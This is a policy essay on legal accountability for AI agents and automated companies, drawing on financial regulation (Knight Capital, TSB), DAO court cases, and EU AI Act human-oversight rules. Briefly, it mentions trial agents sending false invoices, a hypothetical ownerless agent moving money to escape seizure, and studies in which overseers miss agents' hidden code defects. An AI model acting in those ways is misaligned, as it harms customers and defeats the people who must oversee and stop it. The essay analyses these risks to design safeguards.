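The PRA concluded that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. It did not find that he was dishonest or reckless. It set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his annual income of £777,357, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. The reduced fine equalled about five and a half weeks' pay. The two regulators fined TSB itself a total of £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

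The PRA penalized Abarca for accepting a supplier's assurance without testing it. It didn't have to show that he had caused the technical faults or could have spotted them himself, which makes the case a useful precedent for AI agents. A manager who gives an AI agent access to customers' accounts because its developer says it is safe could face the same criticism.

Such cases are rare. After Abarca's case, the PRA fined the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank £118,808. JD Supra's *Former Chief Executive of Bank Fined* counts this as the third successful action against a senior manager under the regime's conduct rules since 2016, and the second about reasonable steps. It is unclear how many have followed. Regulators have investigated far more people than they have fined. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that 47 investigations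 into senior managers were open on 27 April 2022.

A small chance of being fined five weeks' pay would not deter many people. The need for regulators' approval probably deters them more, since a manager who loses the regulators' confidence may never get another senior job in finance. That effect is hard to measure, because nobody counts how often it leads managers to ask for more testing.

### The US market access rule

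A broker connected directly to a stock exchange can send orders far faster than a person could approve them. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which is still in force. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to:

- set limits in advance on how much credit and capital each customer, and the broker itself, can put at risk, and reject any order that would exceed them;
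- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or the number of duplicates;
- let only authorized people and accounts use its trading systems;
- review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify that they comply with the rule.

The broker must keep these limits and checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through the broker can't raise its own credit limit. The broker may let another registered broker that knows the end customer better carry out some of the regulatory checks, but it can't delegate control of the financial limits, and it remains responsible for the whole system.

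The same principle would prevent an AI agent from changing its own spending limit. People would decide in advance, with time to think, how much the agent could risk, and separate software would enforce their decision within a fraction of a second.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012, and Knight had written new code for it. The code went into a router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market.

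The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an old router function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was complete, and didn't retest the function. In late July 2012 a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The instruction that started the new code on seven servers would now start Power Peg on the eighth.

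The timeline below combines the SEC's findings, trading volumes from *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), and the time of the exchange's call from a press report quoted on Slashdot.

- 8:01 a.m.: One of Knight's systems starts e-mailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 of these messages before the market opens, and nobody acts on them.
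- 9:30: Trading opens. The eighth server begins to fill customers' orders again and again, because nothing tells it that they are complete.
- 9:31: Volume across the whole exchange in the first minute is 12% above its recent average.
- 9:33: Volume in the third minute is 116% above average.
- About 9:35: Exchange officials telephone Knight, whose traders and supervisors struggle to find the fault.
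- 9:58: Volume peaks at about six times its usual level.
- About 10:15: Volume is close to normal again.

During the morning, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This started Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reports that, by Knight's own figure, getting out of these positions cost $461.1 million. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router at 9:35, five minutes in, would have limited them to about $51 million.

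When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. Unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that rate, Knight would have passed the limit in less than a second, so only an automatic block could have enforced it. One of Knight's trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies, but the router had none.

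The table compares the rule with what the SEC found at Knight.

| What the rule required | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Block orders that exceed the firm's capital limits | A monitoring screen that didn't show the limits, raise an alert or stop any orders |
| Block erroneous and duplicate orders | Checks on orders entering the router, but no adequate check on what came out |
| Keep a written description of the controls | A document that was still incomplete more than a year after the rule took effect |
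| Review the controls regularly | Reviews that never considered whether the router might malfunction |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The certificate is the part of the rule most like the British regime, and it did the least good. Knight's chief executive signed it in March 2012, five months before the failure. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying full compliance. Eight senior employees had signed a report to him with a similar error. The certification does not seem to have led any of the signatories to ask what would happen if the router went wrong.

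In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The order penalized only the company, not its chief executive.

The fine was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. With that much of its own money at risk, Knight had every reason to prevent the accident, yet it left the gap open for more than a year. The SEC thought that having a second technician check the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight would have benefited more from somebody insisting on a particular check than from economists' usual remedy for carelessness, which is to make the careless party pay.

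### Who answers for a financial firm's AI agents

British regulators have decided to rely on the Senior Managers regime for AI rather than write new rules. In December 2025 the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months". He also said the FCA would intervene only over "egregious failures that are not dealt with", according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025). The regulators told members of Parliament that firms didn't need a separate senior manager for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects responsibility to fall mainly on the executive in charge of a firm's internal operations and technology.

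In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers should have before they rely on AI, and on their accountability for harm it causes. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reports that witnesses had told the committee firms had "little practical clarity" about how existing rules applied to AI. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* (2026) reports that the industry was more content than the committee with existing rules, since new standards would overlap with them.

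In July an FCA executive director, Sheldon Mills, published a review of AI in retail finance that the regulator's board had commissioned. It sorts uses of AI into five levels, which Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) and Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) both discuss. Suppose a bank uses AI to refund victims of card fraud. The levels would look roughly like this:

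- Operator: A clerk asks the AI to summarize a claim.
- Collaborator: The clerk and the AI plan and investigate the claim together.
- Consultant: The AI leads the investigation, and the clerk guides it.
- Approver: The AI prepares the refund, and the clerk signs it off.
- Observer: The AI pays refunds within rules the bank has approved, and the clerk monitors it.

The Mills Review found the Senior Managers regime robust where AI supports human decisions but under pressure at the approver and observer levels, according to TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*. The FCA plans to keep its own supervisory AI below the observer level, Slaughter and May notes. Knight's staff were already observers in 2012, although their router was ordinary software that followed fixed instructions.

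Financial regulation assumes that the people in charge know the risks of their business and can control them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI agents put pressure on that assumption. An agent chooses how to reach the goal its user sets, and may do so in ways nobody expected. Its developer may also know about weaknesses that the bank does not. A manager could then argue that she took every reasonable step given what she knew. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but hold developers and other suppliers responsible in proportion to their knowledge and control.

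Limits like those in the US rule partly answer this objection, because a manager can set them by judging how much damage the firm can tolerate, without predicting how the software will fail. A cap on Knight's total position would have stopped the losses whether the cause was an old function, a typing mistake or a hacker. But caps work best when the damage can be measured before it happens. If an AI adviser put 10,000 savers into slightly unsuitable products, each sale could be small, correctly priced and well within every limit.

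On 19 October the FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor AI practice. It expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems and thinks many firms invest too little in governance, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that a firm should be able to explain who oversees an AI model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it.

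This settles who answers for an AI agent in a British financial firm more clearly than how much that person must do. The guidance creates no new expectations, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes its examples as illustrative. The committee had asked for something more comprehensive. The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents that would cover their identity, the authority people delegate to them, and accountability for what they do. The government and the regulators want to halve the burden of the Senior Managers regime while keeping individual accountability "robust", according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. They may manage both by cutting paperwork, but that is less likely if they cut the documents that show who was responsible for what.

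### What makes the duties enforceable

Financial firms need a licence to do business, and they lose their future profits if a regulator withdraws it, so they can be penalized even when they have little money. In the false-invoice example from Argentina, the company had so little money that deterring its owner also required the risk of a personal punishment she would pay about $657,000 to avoid. The risk of losing a licence would deter her just as well if the licence was worth that much to her in future profits, as an established broker's easily could be. It would not deter her if she could get another licence under a new company's name. Approving individuals as well as firms helps to prevent this, because the regulator can recognize her when she applies again.

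Regulators rarely close large firms. TSB and Knight both stayed in business, and closing TSB would have hurt its 5 million customers more than its faulty computers did. The threat of closure is probably most credible against small firms, and most automated companies are likely to start small.

An ordinary company has no such licence, only a registration that its founder can replace cheaply and often within a day. Disqualification can keep a person from directing companies, but usually only after someone has investigated a failure. Financial firms must also hold minimum capital, so there is normally money to pay a fine, whereas the charger company could have $10,000 or nothing.

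Another difference is that regulators inspect brokers' controls. Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers keep a written description of these controls, partly so that examiners can read it. Examiners from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers, have used the rule to find weaknesses before they caused an accident. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* reports that some firms relied on vendors' controls without understanding how they worked, and that some let a trading venue set their financial limits. Nobody inspects the charger company in this way. The British registrar verifies its director's identity but doesn't ask whether he can stop the software.

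Inspection also has limits. The SEC took its first action under the rule only after Knight had lost more than $460 million, and the PRA fined Abarca five years after TSB's customers lost access to their accounts.

A fixed list of duties makes a breach much easier to prove. The SEC could compare Knight's controls with the rule, paragraph by paragraph, without showing that any particular employee had been careless. The PRA could point to responsibilities that TSB had assigned to Abarca in writing. A director of an ordinary British company owes the company reasonable care, but no document has to state which software he is responsible for or what he must check. The company would usually have to enforce this duty of care, and its owner may have told him not to check the software.

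A legislature could write such a list for every automated company. It might require a spending cap that the agent can't alter, records that it can't delete, and a named person who has tested the off switch. Enforcing the list would be harder than writing it. Without inspections, nobody would learn that a company had ignored it until something went wrong, and by then a company with no licence or capital might have nothing to lose. Delaware's draft provides more means of enforcement than Argentina's bill, since an official must approve each participant and can suspend it.

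Supervising AI-run companies as fully as financial firms would be expensive. TSB paid its chief information officer more in a year than most small companies earn, and a charger company couldn't afford someone like him. It would be cheaper to rely on the licensed firms that automated companies already depend on. The SEC calls brokers "gatekeepers to the financial markets" because the rule makes them control their customers' orders as well as their own. Banks could have a similar duty to cap what an AI agent can spend from a customer's account, with a senior manager at the bank responsible for the cap.

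The charger company's director would set the cap with the bank, and the agent couldn't raise it. The cap would limit reckless purchases at little cost to the company. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending false invoices or selling dangerous chargers, and a company that kept its money in bitcoin could avoid the bank.

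## Court cases about organizations with no named person in charge

Courts have had to work out who answers for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) after they start operating, whereas financial regulators find out who answers for a bank's software before the bank opens. The DAOs in the best-known US cases had no director and no address, so judges applied old rules about people who run something together. These rules can be harsher on them than company law is.

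### How Ooki's founders gave it away

bZeroX, a Delaware LLC, ran a website where anyone could bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, held "administrator keys", digital credentials that let them rewrite the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates bets of this kind, requires such businesses to register and to check who their customers are. bZeroX did neither, and advertised the lack of checks as an advantage.

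In August 2021 the founders transferred the keys to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders would vote on how to use them. Kistner told users on a public call that regulators could ask for compliance but the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community". The CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* quotes the call as evidence of the founders' motive for the transfer.

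The business continued much as before. The day after the transfer, Bean and Kistner proposed a budget for marketing, operations and legal costs, and the token holders approved it.

In September 2022 bZeroX and its founders, Bean and Kistner, settled with the CFTC for $250,000 without admitting or denying its findings. The CFTC held the founders liable for the LLC's violations because they had controlled it. For the period after they gave the business to the community, it held them liable as members of an unincorporated for-profit association. Members of such an association are personally liable for its debts, so the founders lost their limited liability through the transfer.

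The settlement also barred both men from any further part in running the DAO. That was a reasonable penalty, but it removed the two members the CFTC had been able to name.

### Serving a lawsuit through a chat box

The CFTC sued Ooki DAO itself on the day of the settlement. A court can't normally proceed until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki had no address and no known officer. The CFTC sent the papers through the help chat box on Ooki's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Soon afterwards, somebody on the forum acknowledged the lawsuit and discussed what to do next.

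Four outside groups objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. At a hearing in December 2022, the CFTC mentioned for the first time that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California told the agency to serve both of them too, in his *Order to Serve Individuals or Show Cause* (2022). He then accepted that Ooki had received the papers.

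This method would be easy to use against an automated company, since most will have a chat box and an AI agent will probably read whatever arrives in it. But Orrick approved the method because it was likely to reach the token holders, and the forum post suggested that it had reached them. Papers sent to an agent that nobody supervises might not reach a human.

The objectors also argued that Ooki was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick's answer, in the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), was that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, and could now sue the group that held them. Under California law, an unincorporated association needs:

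- two or more persons who have joined by mutual consent;
- a common lawful purpose;
- a common name, in circumstances where fairness requires treating the group as a legal entity.

Token holders had joined voluntarily, because anyone who didn't want the power to vote could sell their tokens. The objectors cited rulings that street gangs aren't associations because they have no lawful purpose. Orrick replied that running an exchange is lawful if the operator follows the rules. On fairness, he wrote that the platform was allegedly breaking federal law and "someone must be responsible".

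The first requirement would be hard to meet if AI agents held all the tokens. Software isn't a person, so a court would have to treat the agents' votes as those of the people or companies that owned the agents. If nobody owned the agents, there would be no association to sue.

### What the Ooki judgment achieved

Ooki never defended itself. Anyone who appeared on its behalf risked being treated as a member and becoming personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. In June 2023 Judge Orrick gave the CFTC a default judgment. In a default judgment the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the case is a weaker precedent than a contested one, although Orrick had already heard the main legal arguments from the objectors.

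The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) set the penalty at $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations. Orrick also permanently banned Ooki from trading and ordered it to take down its website. He thought closing the site might be the only way to make the ban effective.

Because Ooki was unlikely to obey, the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) also binds any firm in the United States that hosts Ooki's website or registers its domain name. Once such a firm learns of the order, it must remove the offending pages, preserve its records, and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki sites.

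The CFTC (2023) called the result a "sweeping victory", but its statement lists only what the court ordered, not what anyone paid or shut down. It is unclear whether the CFTC has collected any of the $643,542. The DAO's members controlled its treasury by voting, so a court couldn't simply order a bank to hand over the money. The order to web hosts doesn't cover hosts abroad, and removing a website leaves the code on the blockchain, where a skilled user can still reach it.

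### Investors as accidental partners

Lido DAO is a much bigger business. It pools customers' ether, a cryptocurrency, and uses it to earn rewards for verifying blockchain transactions, keeping 5% of the rewards. By late 2024 it was allegedly handling more than $30 billion, making about $50 million a year and employing over 70 people. One founder lived in Cyprus, another lived in the Cocos Islands, an Australian territory, and the third's location was apparently unknown.

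Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss. He sued Lido, arguing that it should have registered the tokens as securities. The founders were apparently out of reach, so he also sued four investment firms that had bought tokens, including Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

His case against them relies on partnership law. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". Partners are normally jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole debt from any one of them, and that partner can then seek the others' shares from them.

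In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria let most of *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al* proceed (Chhabria, 2024). An entity called Dolphin had argued that Lido was just autonomous software. Chhabria answered that Lido allegedly held votes, kept a treasury and hired staff, which are things that people do. Dolphin's argument would be stronger for an automated company with no staff and no votes.

The investors pointed out that a partnership normally admits new partners only if all existing partners consent, but anyone could buy Lido's tokens. Chhabria replied that partners can change this rule by agreement, and that Lido's founders had presumably done so when they designed the tokens.

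What each investor had allegedly done decided whether it stayed in the case:

- Paradigm bought a tenth of all the tokens and helped to guide Lido's development.
- Andreessen Horowitz spent $70 million on tokens and announced that it would take part in governance.
- Dragonfly, which Chhabria considered a closer call, used its tokens to vote for Lido to sell it more tokens.
- Robot Ventures bought an unknown number of tokens. Chhabria dismissed the claim against it because Samuels hadn't alleged that it took any part in governance, though he could try to add it back if he found evidence.

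Chhabria decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough. It is unclear whether any court has since ruled on whether they are true.

Courts and regulators haven't agreed on which token holders count as members. Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* describes an earlier California ruling that anyone who held a DAO's governance tokens at the relevant time could be liable. The CFTC counted people who had voted. Under *Samuels*, only those able to take a meaningful part in management count.

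Suppose the phone-charger company were a DAO with 1,000 token holders and no registered company, and one of its chargers burned down the $1 million warehouse. The table shows who might owe the full $1 million.

| Test of membership | Holder who never votes | Small holder who voted once | Investor with 10% who votes and advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held tokens | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Voted | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
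| Could take a meaningful part in management | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable |

The first test is harsh on someone who spent $50 on tokens and forgot about them. The other two are fairer, but they give investors a reason to stay out of management. An investor who reads the AI agent's logs and votes to fix the batteries risks owing $1 million, while one who ignores the business may owe nothing. A legislature that wanted more human oversight would prefer to give investors a reason to get involved.

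Partnership liability is nonetheless the closest US law comes to an automatic minimum of accountability. It applies even if nobody registers the business or appoints a director, and it puts the personal assets of everyone who runs the business at risk. A lone founder who runs an agent without forming a company is similarly exposed, because she personally owes all of the business's debts.

The rule is also cheap to avoid. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recommends forming a legal entity that protects investors. An LLC does this for a small fee, which the founder of a memberless LLC would presumably pay. The rule therefore mainly affects people who didn't register a company, whether or not their business is more dangerous than a registered one.

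### Code that nobody can change

Orrick's reasoning depended on the administrator keys, but nobody holds such keys to the main pools of Tornado Cash. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose deposit funded which withdrawal. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to alter or delete the main pools. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money.

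Six users challenged the sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest, and the court held that the unchangeable programs weren't property, because nobody could own them, control them or stop others from using them. The court left any gap in the law for Congress to fill. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

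The ruling interprets only one sanctions law. It doesn't give autonomous software a general immunity or protect the people who wrote the software. A Dutch court had already sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on two more serious charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions, so prosecutors can try him again on both. Storm later asked the judge to set the conviction aside, and it is unclear whether he has succeeded.

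Storm's prosecutors relied partly on the components that people still ran, such as the website through which most customers reached the pools. The same approach would often succeed against an automated company, because its founder may have given up control of the agent but kept the domain name or the bank account.

An AI agent is also easier to stop than Tornado Cash. Thousands of computers keep Ethereum programs such as Tornado Cash available, and users pay for each transaction. A large language model needs far more computing power than a blockchain can supply, so an agent that uses such a model has to rent servers or pay for access to the model. Whoever supplies the servers or the model can cut the agent off, even if nobody owns it.

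### Wyoming's two answers

A 2021 Wyoming law lets a DAO avoid partnership liability by registering as a special kind of LLC, with a registered agent in the state. As passed, the law allowed code to manage the company only if somebody could still update that code, which would have excluded a company built on programs like Tornado Cash's pools. But the law doesn't require whoever can update the code to be a named human, and members owe each other no duty of care or loyalty unless their agreement creates one.

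In 2024 Wyoming created a legal form called the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA. A DUNA must have at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose, but it can run a business to fund that purpose and can pay members reasonable amounts for their work. Members aren't liable for its debts merely because they are members, and it doesn't have to publish their names.

A minimum of 100 members does little for accountability unless somebody verifies who the members are, even though Britain requires only one human director. One person can open 100 cryptocurrency wallets in an afternoon, and a company can also be a member. Argentina's bill is stricter on this point because it would require a DAO to verify its members' identities.

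Even 100 real members may have little reason to watch an AI agent. Suppose the members of the charger company would share any loss equally, and a $5,000 safety check would remove a 1% risk of the $1 million fire. The check would save the group a net $5,000 on average, or $50 per member. A member who spent two hours reading the proposal would gain that $50 only if her vote changed the result. Under the DUNA's liability shield, she wouldn't owe anything for the fire. One director who risked a $5,000 fine for skipping the check would have a much stronger reason to read the proposal.

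The large membership makes it harder for one founder to run the organization secretly, if the members are independent of her. It might also help an investigator, who could question 100 people instead of one. But if none of them had a duty to know what the agent was doing, each could truthfully say they didn't know.

### When the owner is dead or missing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, but the agent keeps running for years and then harms somebody. They argue that a legal system that looks for a responsible person would not find one.

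An owner's death alone shouldn't leave an AI agent with no one in charge. Her property passes to her heirs, or usually to the state if she has none, and an executor manages her estate in the meantime. An executor who knows about the agent can switch it off or sell it. Problems arise if nobody knows the agent exists, or if only the owner knew the password.

A living owner who hides is harder to deal with. She may have a reason to hide because, as Fagan points out, an agent with no traceable owner can escape tax and undercut competitors that pay it. If the software runs on a server that only one person uses, Fagan would treat that person as its owner. If it runs on a shared cloud service, where the server is weaker evidence of who owns the software, he proposes giving the agent to whoever first takes control of it.

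Courts can already act against property whose owner is missing, as with the casks of wine. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind companies in several countries, so maritime law lets courts arrest the ship. If the owner doesn't come forward to defend it, the court can sell the ship and pay the victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating an ownerless agent similarly, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software.

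Seizing the agent's money would give a hidden owner a reason to appear in court, as arresting a ship does. Seizing the agent itself might be less effective than arresting a ship, which can be in only one port and is usually worth something. The agent may have copies in several countries, and a seized copy might have little value because anyone could download the same software for free.

The agent's suppliers are a better target than its code. If the charger company's agent had no known owner, the authorities could act in this order:

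1. Order the cloud host to copy the server and preserve its logs.
2. Freeze the company's bank account and any digital dollars whose issuer can block them.
3. Tell the payment processor to stop sending customers' money to the agent.
4. Have the host and the model's provider cut the agent off.

The order matters. Suppose the agent holds $25,000 in a bank, $10,000 in digital dollars and $5,000 in bitcoin, and the only key to the bitcoin is on the server. If the host wiped the server first, nobody could recover the bitcoin or the evidence. If the authorities told the agent about the case before freezing the accounts, it might move the money to pay its bills elsewhere.

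The Ooki judgment is a partial model for these orders because it ordered web hosts to remove pages and preserve records. It also shows their main limit, which is that US court orders may have no effect on a host abroad. An agent that pays a foreign host in bitcoin and runs a freely available model on rented machines would escape most of these measures. But it would still need customers, and if it sold physical goods such as phone chargers, it would have to ship them from somewhere.

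The preserved records could also identify the founder years later. Somebody had to open the hosting account and pay the first bill before the agent earned anything, and the records may include a card payment or a login from a home address.

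## The EU duty of human oversight and whether people can fulfil it

In the DAO cases, courts looked for a responsible person after something had gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies to assign someone beforehand who can watch certain AI systems while they run and stop them if necessary. However, the Act applies to particular uses of AI rather than to companies run by AI. Experiments also suggest that overseers miss many of the errors they are meant to catch.

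### What articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly a rule for providers, the firms that develop "high-risk" AI systems or sell them under their own name. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions;
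- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the organizations that use these systems. A deployer must assign oversight to natural persons with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in the work. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules they already have.

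Neither article requires a human to approve each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this with article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a human to take part in the decision. Under article 14, the overseer is outside the normal decision process and intervenes when necessary. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that this can protect people better, which is plausible if the alternative is a person who routinely approves decisions without examining them.

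The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted face out of a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two can work for the same organization, and one of them can be the system's operator, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

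Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Both articles are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which the delay covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

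### Which parts of an automated company the duty reaches

Annex III lists uses in areas such as employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but running a company is not one of them. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the listed uses that businesses are most likely to encounter are screening CVs, scoring interviews, allocating tasks, monitoring performance and assessing credit.

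Suppose the phone-charger company operates in the EU after December 2027, and its AI agent does everything in this table.

| What the agent does | Does it need a human overseer under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Ranks applicants for a packing job | Yes |
| Scores the packers' performance or recommends dismissing one | Yes |
| Checks whether a consumer is creditworthy enough to pay in instalments | Yes |
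| Gives a retail company 30 days to pay | No, because the credit category protects individuals |
| Chooses stock, sets prices and orders from suppliers | No |
| Sends invoices | No |

The Act would therefore leave out much of what has gone wrong in trials of AI-run businesses. It wouldn't require anyone to oversee an agent that sent false invoices, as one did in Bottleneck Labs' trial, or one that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The café's agent would need an overseer if it chose the staff.

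For those uses, article 26 sets a minimum of human involvement, because the company must assign oversight to a natural person. The overseer doesn't have to be a director or even an employee, so the charger company could pay an outside recruiter to do it. A company that employed nobody and gave consumers no credit might not need an overseer.

The duty is also weak on accountability. Articles 14 and 26 place obligations on companies and set no penalty for an overseer who neglects the job. A regulator could fine the charger company for appointing an incompetent overseer, but a fine is a weak deterrent for a company with only $10,000. The person watching the software under the EU's rule may never have to explain anything to a court, whereas Britain's rule on directors gives a court somebody to summon, though that person may know nothing about the software.

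### Two early warnings

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies from around the world, 23 of which were enacted or proposed laws. All of them give people a role in checking government algorithms. For example, a judge may decide whether to follow software's estimate of a defendant's risk. Green found that the policies rarely cited evidence that people could do this checking, and that most research suggested they couldn't do it reliably.

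Green also concludes that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor blame the junior official who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before they start using it.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019) describes how people can be blamed for automated systems they could barely control. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system and its makers by taking the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

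One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she points out that the designers had given them the wrong information and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

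Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Experiments on blame have had mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people shifted responsibility onto the human in a team with an AI. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study that found the same tendency when a human and an automated driver both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. It also cites a survey in which respondents expected developers to pay more than users for harm caused by machines. People may find it easy to blame an overseer, but they sometimes hold the developer responsible as well.

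### Experiments on overseers

The experiment most relevant to the AI Act tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two uses the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission (2025) reported that human oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. Its researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants with advice from an AI system. Some got a system programmed to be fair, and others got one that discriminated. According to the Commission's summary, the professionals were equally likely to follow either system.

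The fair system did reduce gender bias in their choices, so the quality of the software mattered even though the overseers didn't distinguish good advice from bad. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training might not change that, since an overseer also needs a reason to object when the company benefits from the error.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to each oversee an AI agent writing code for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. In one billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

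Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases, but often they just reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. A useful test of the billing code would have been to enter a charge and an equal refund and check that the balance came to zero.

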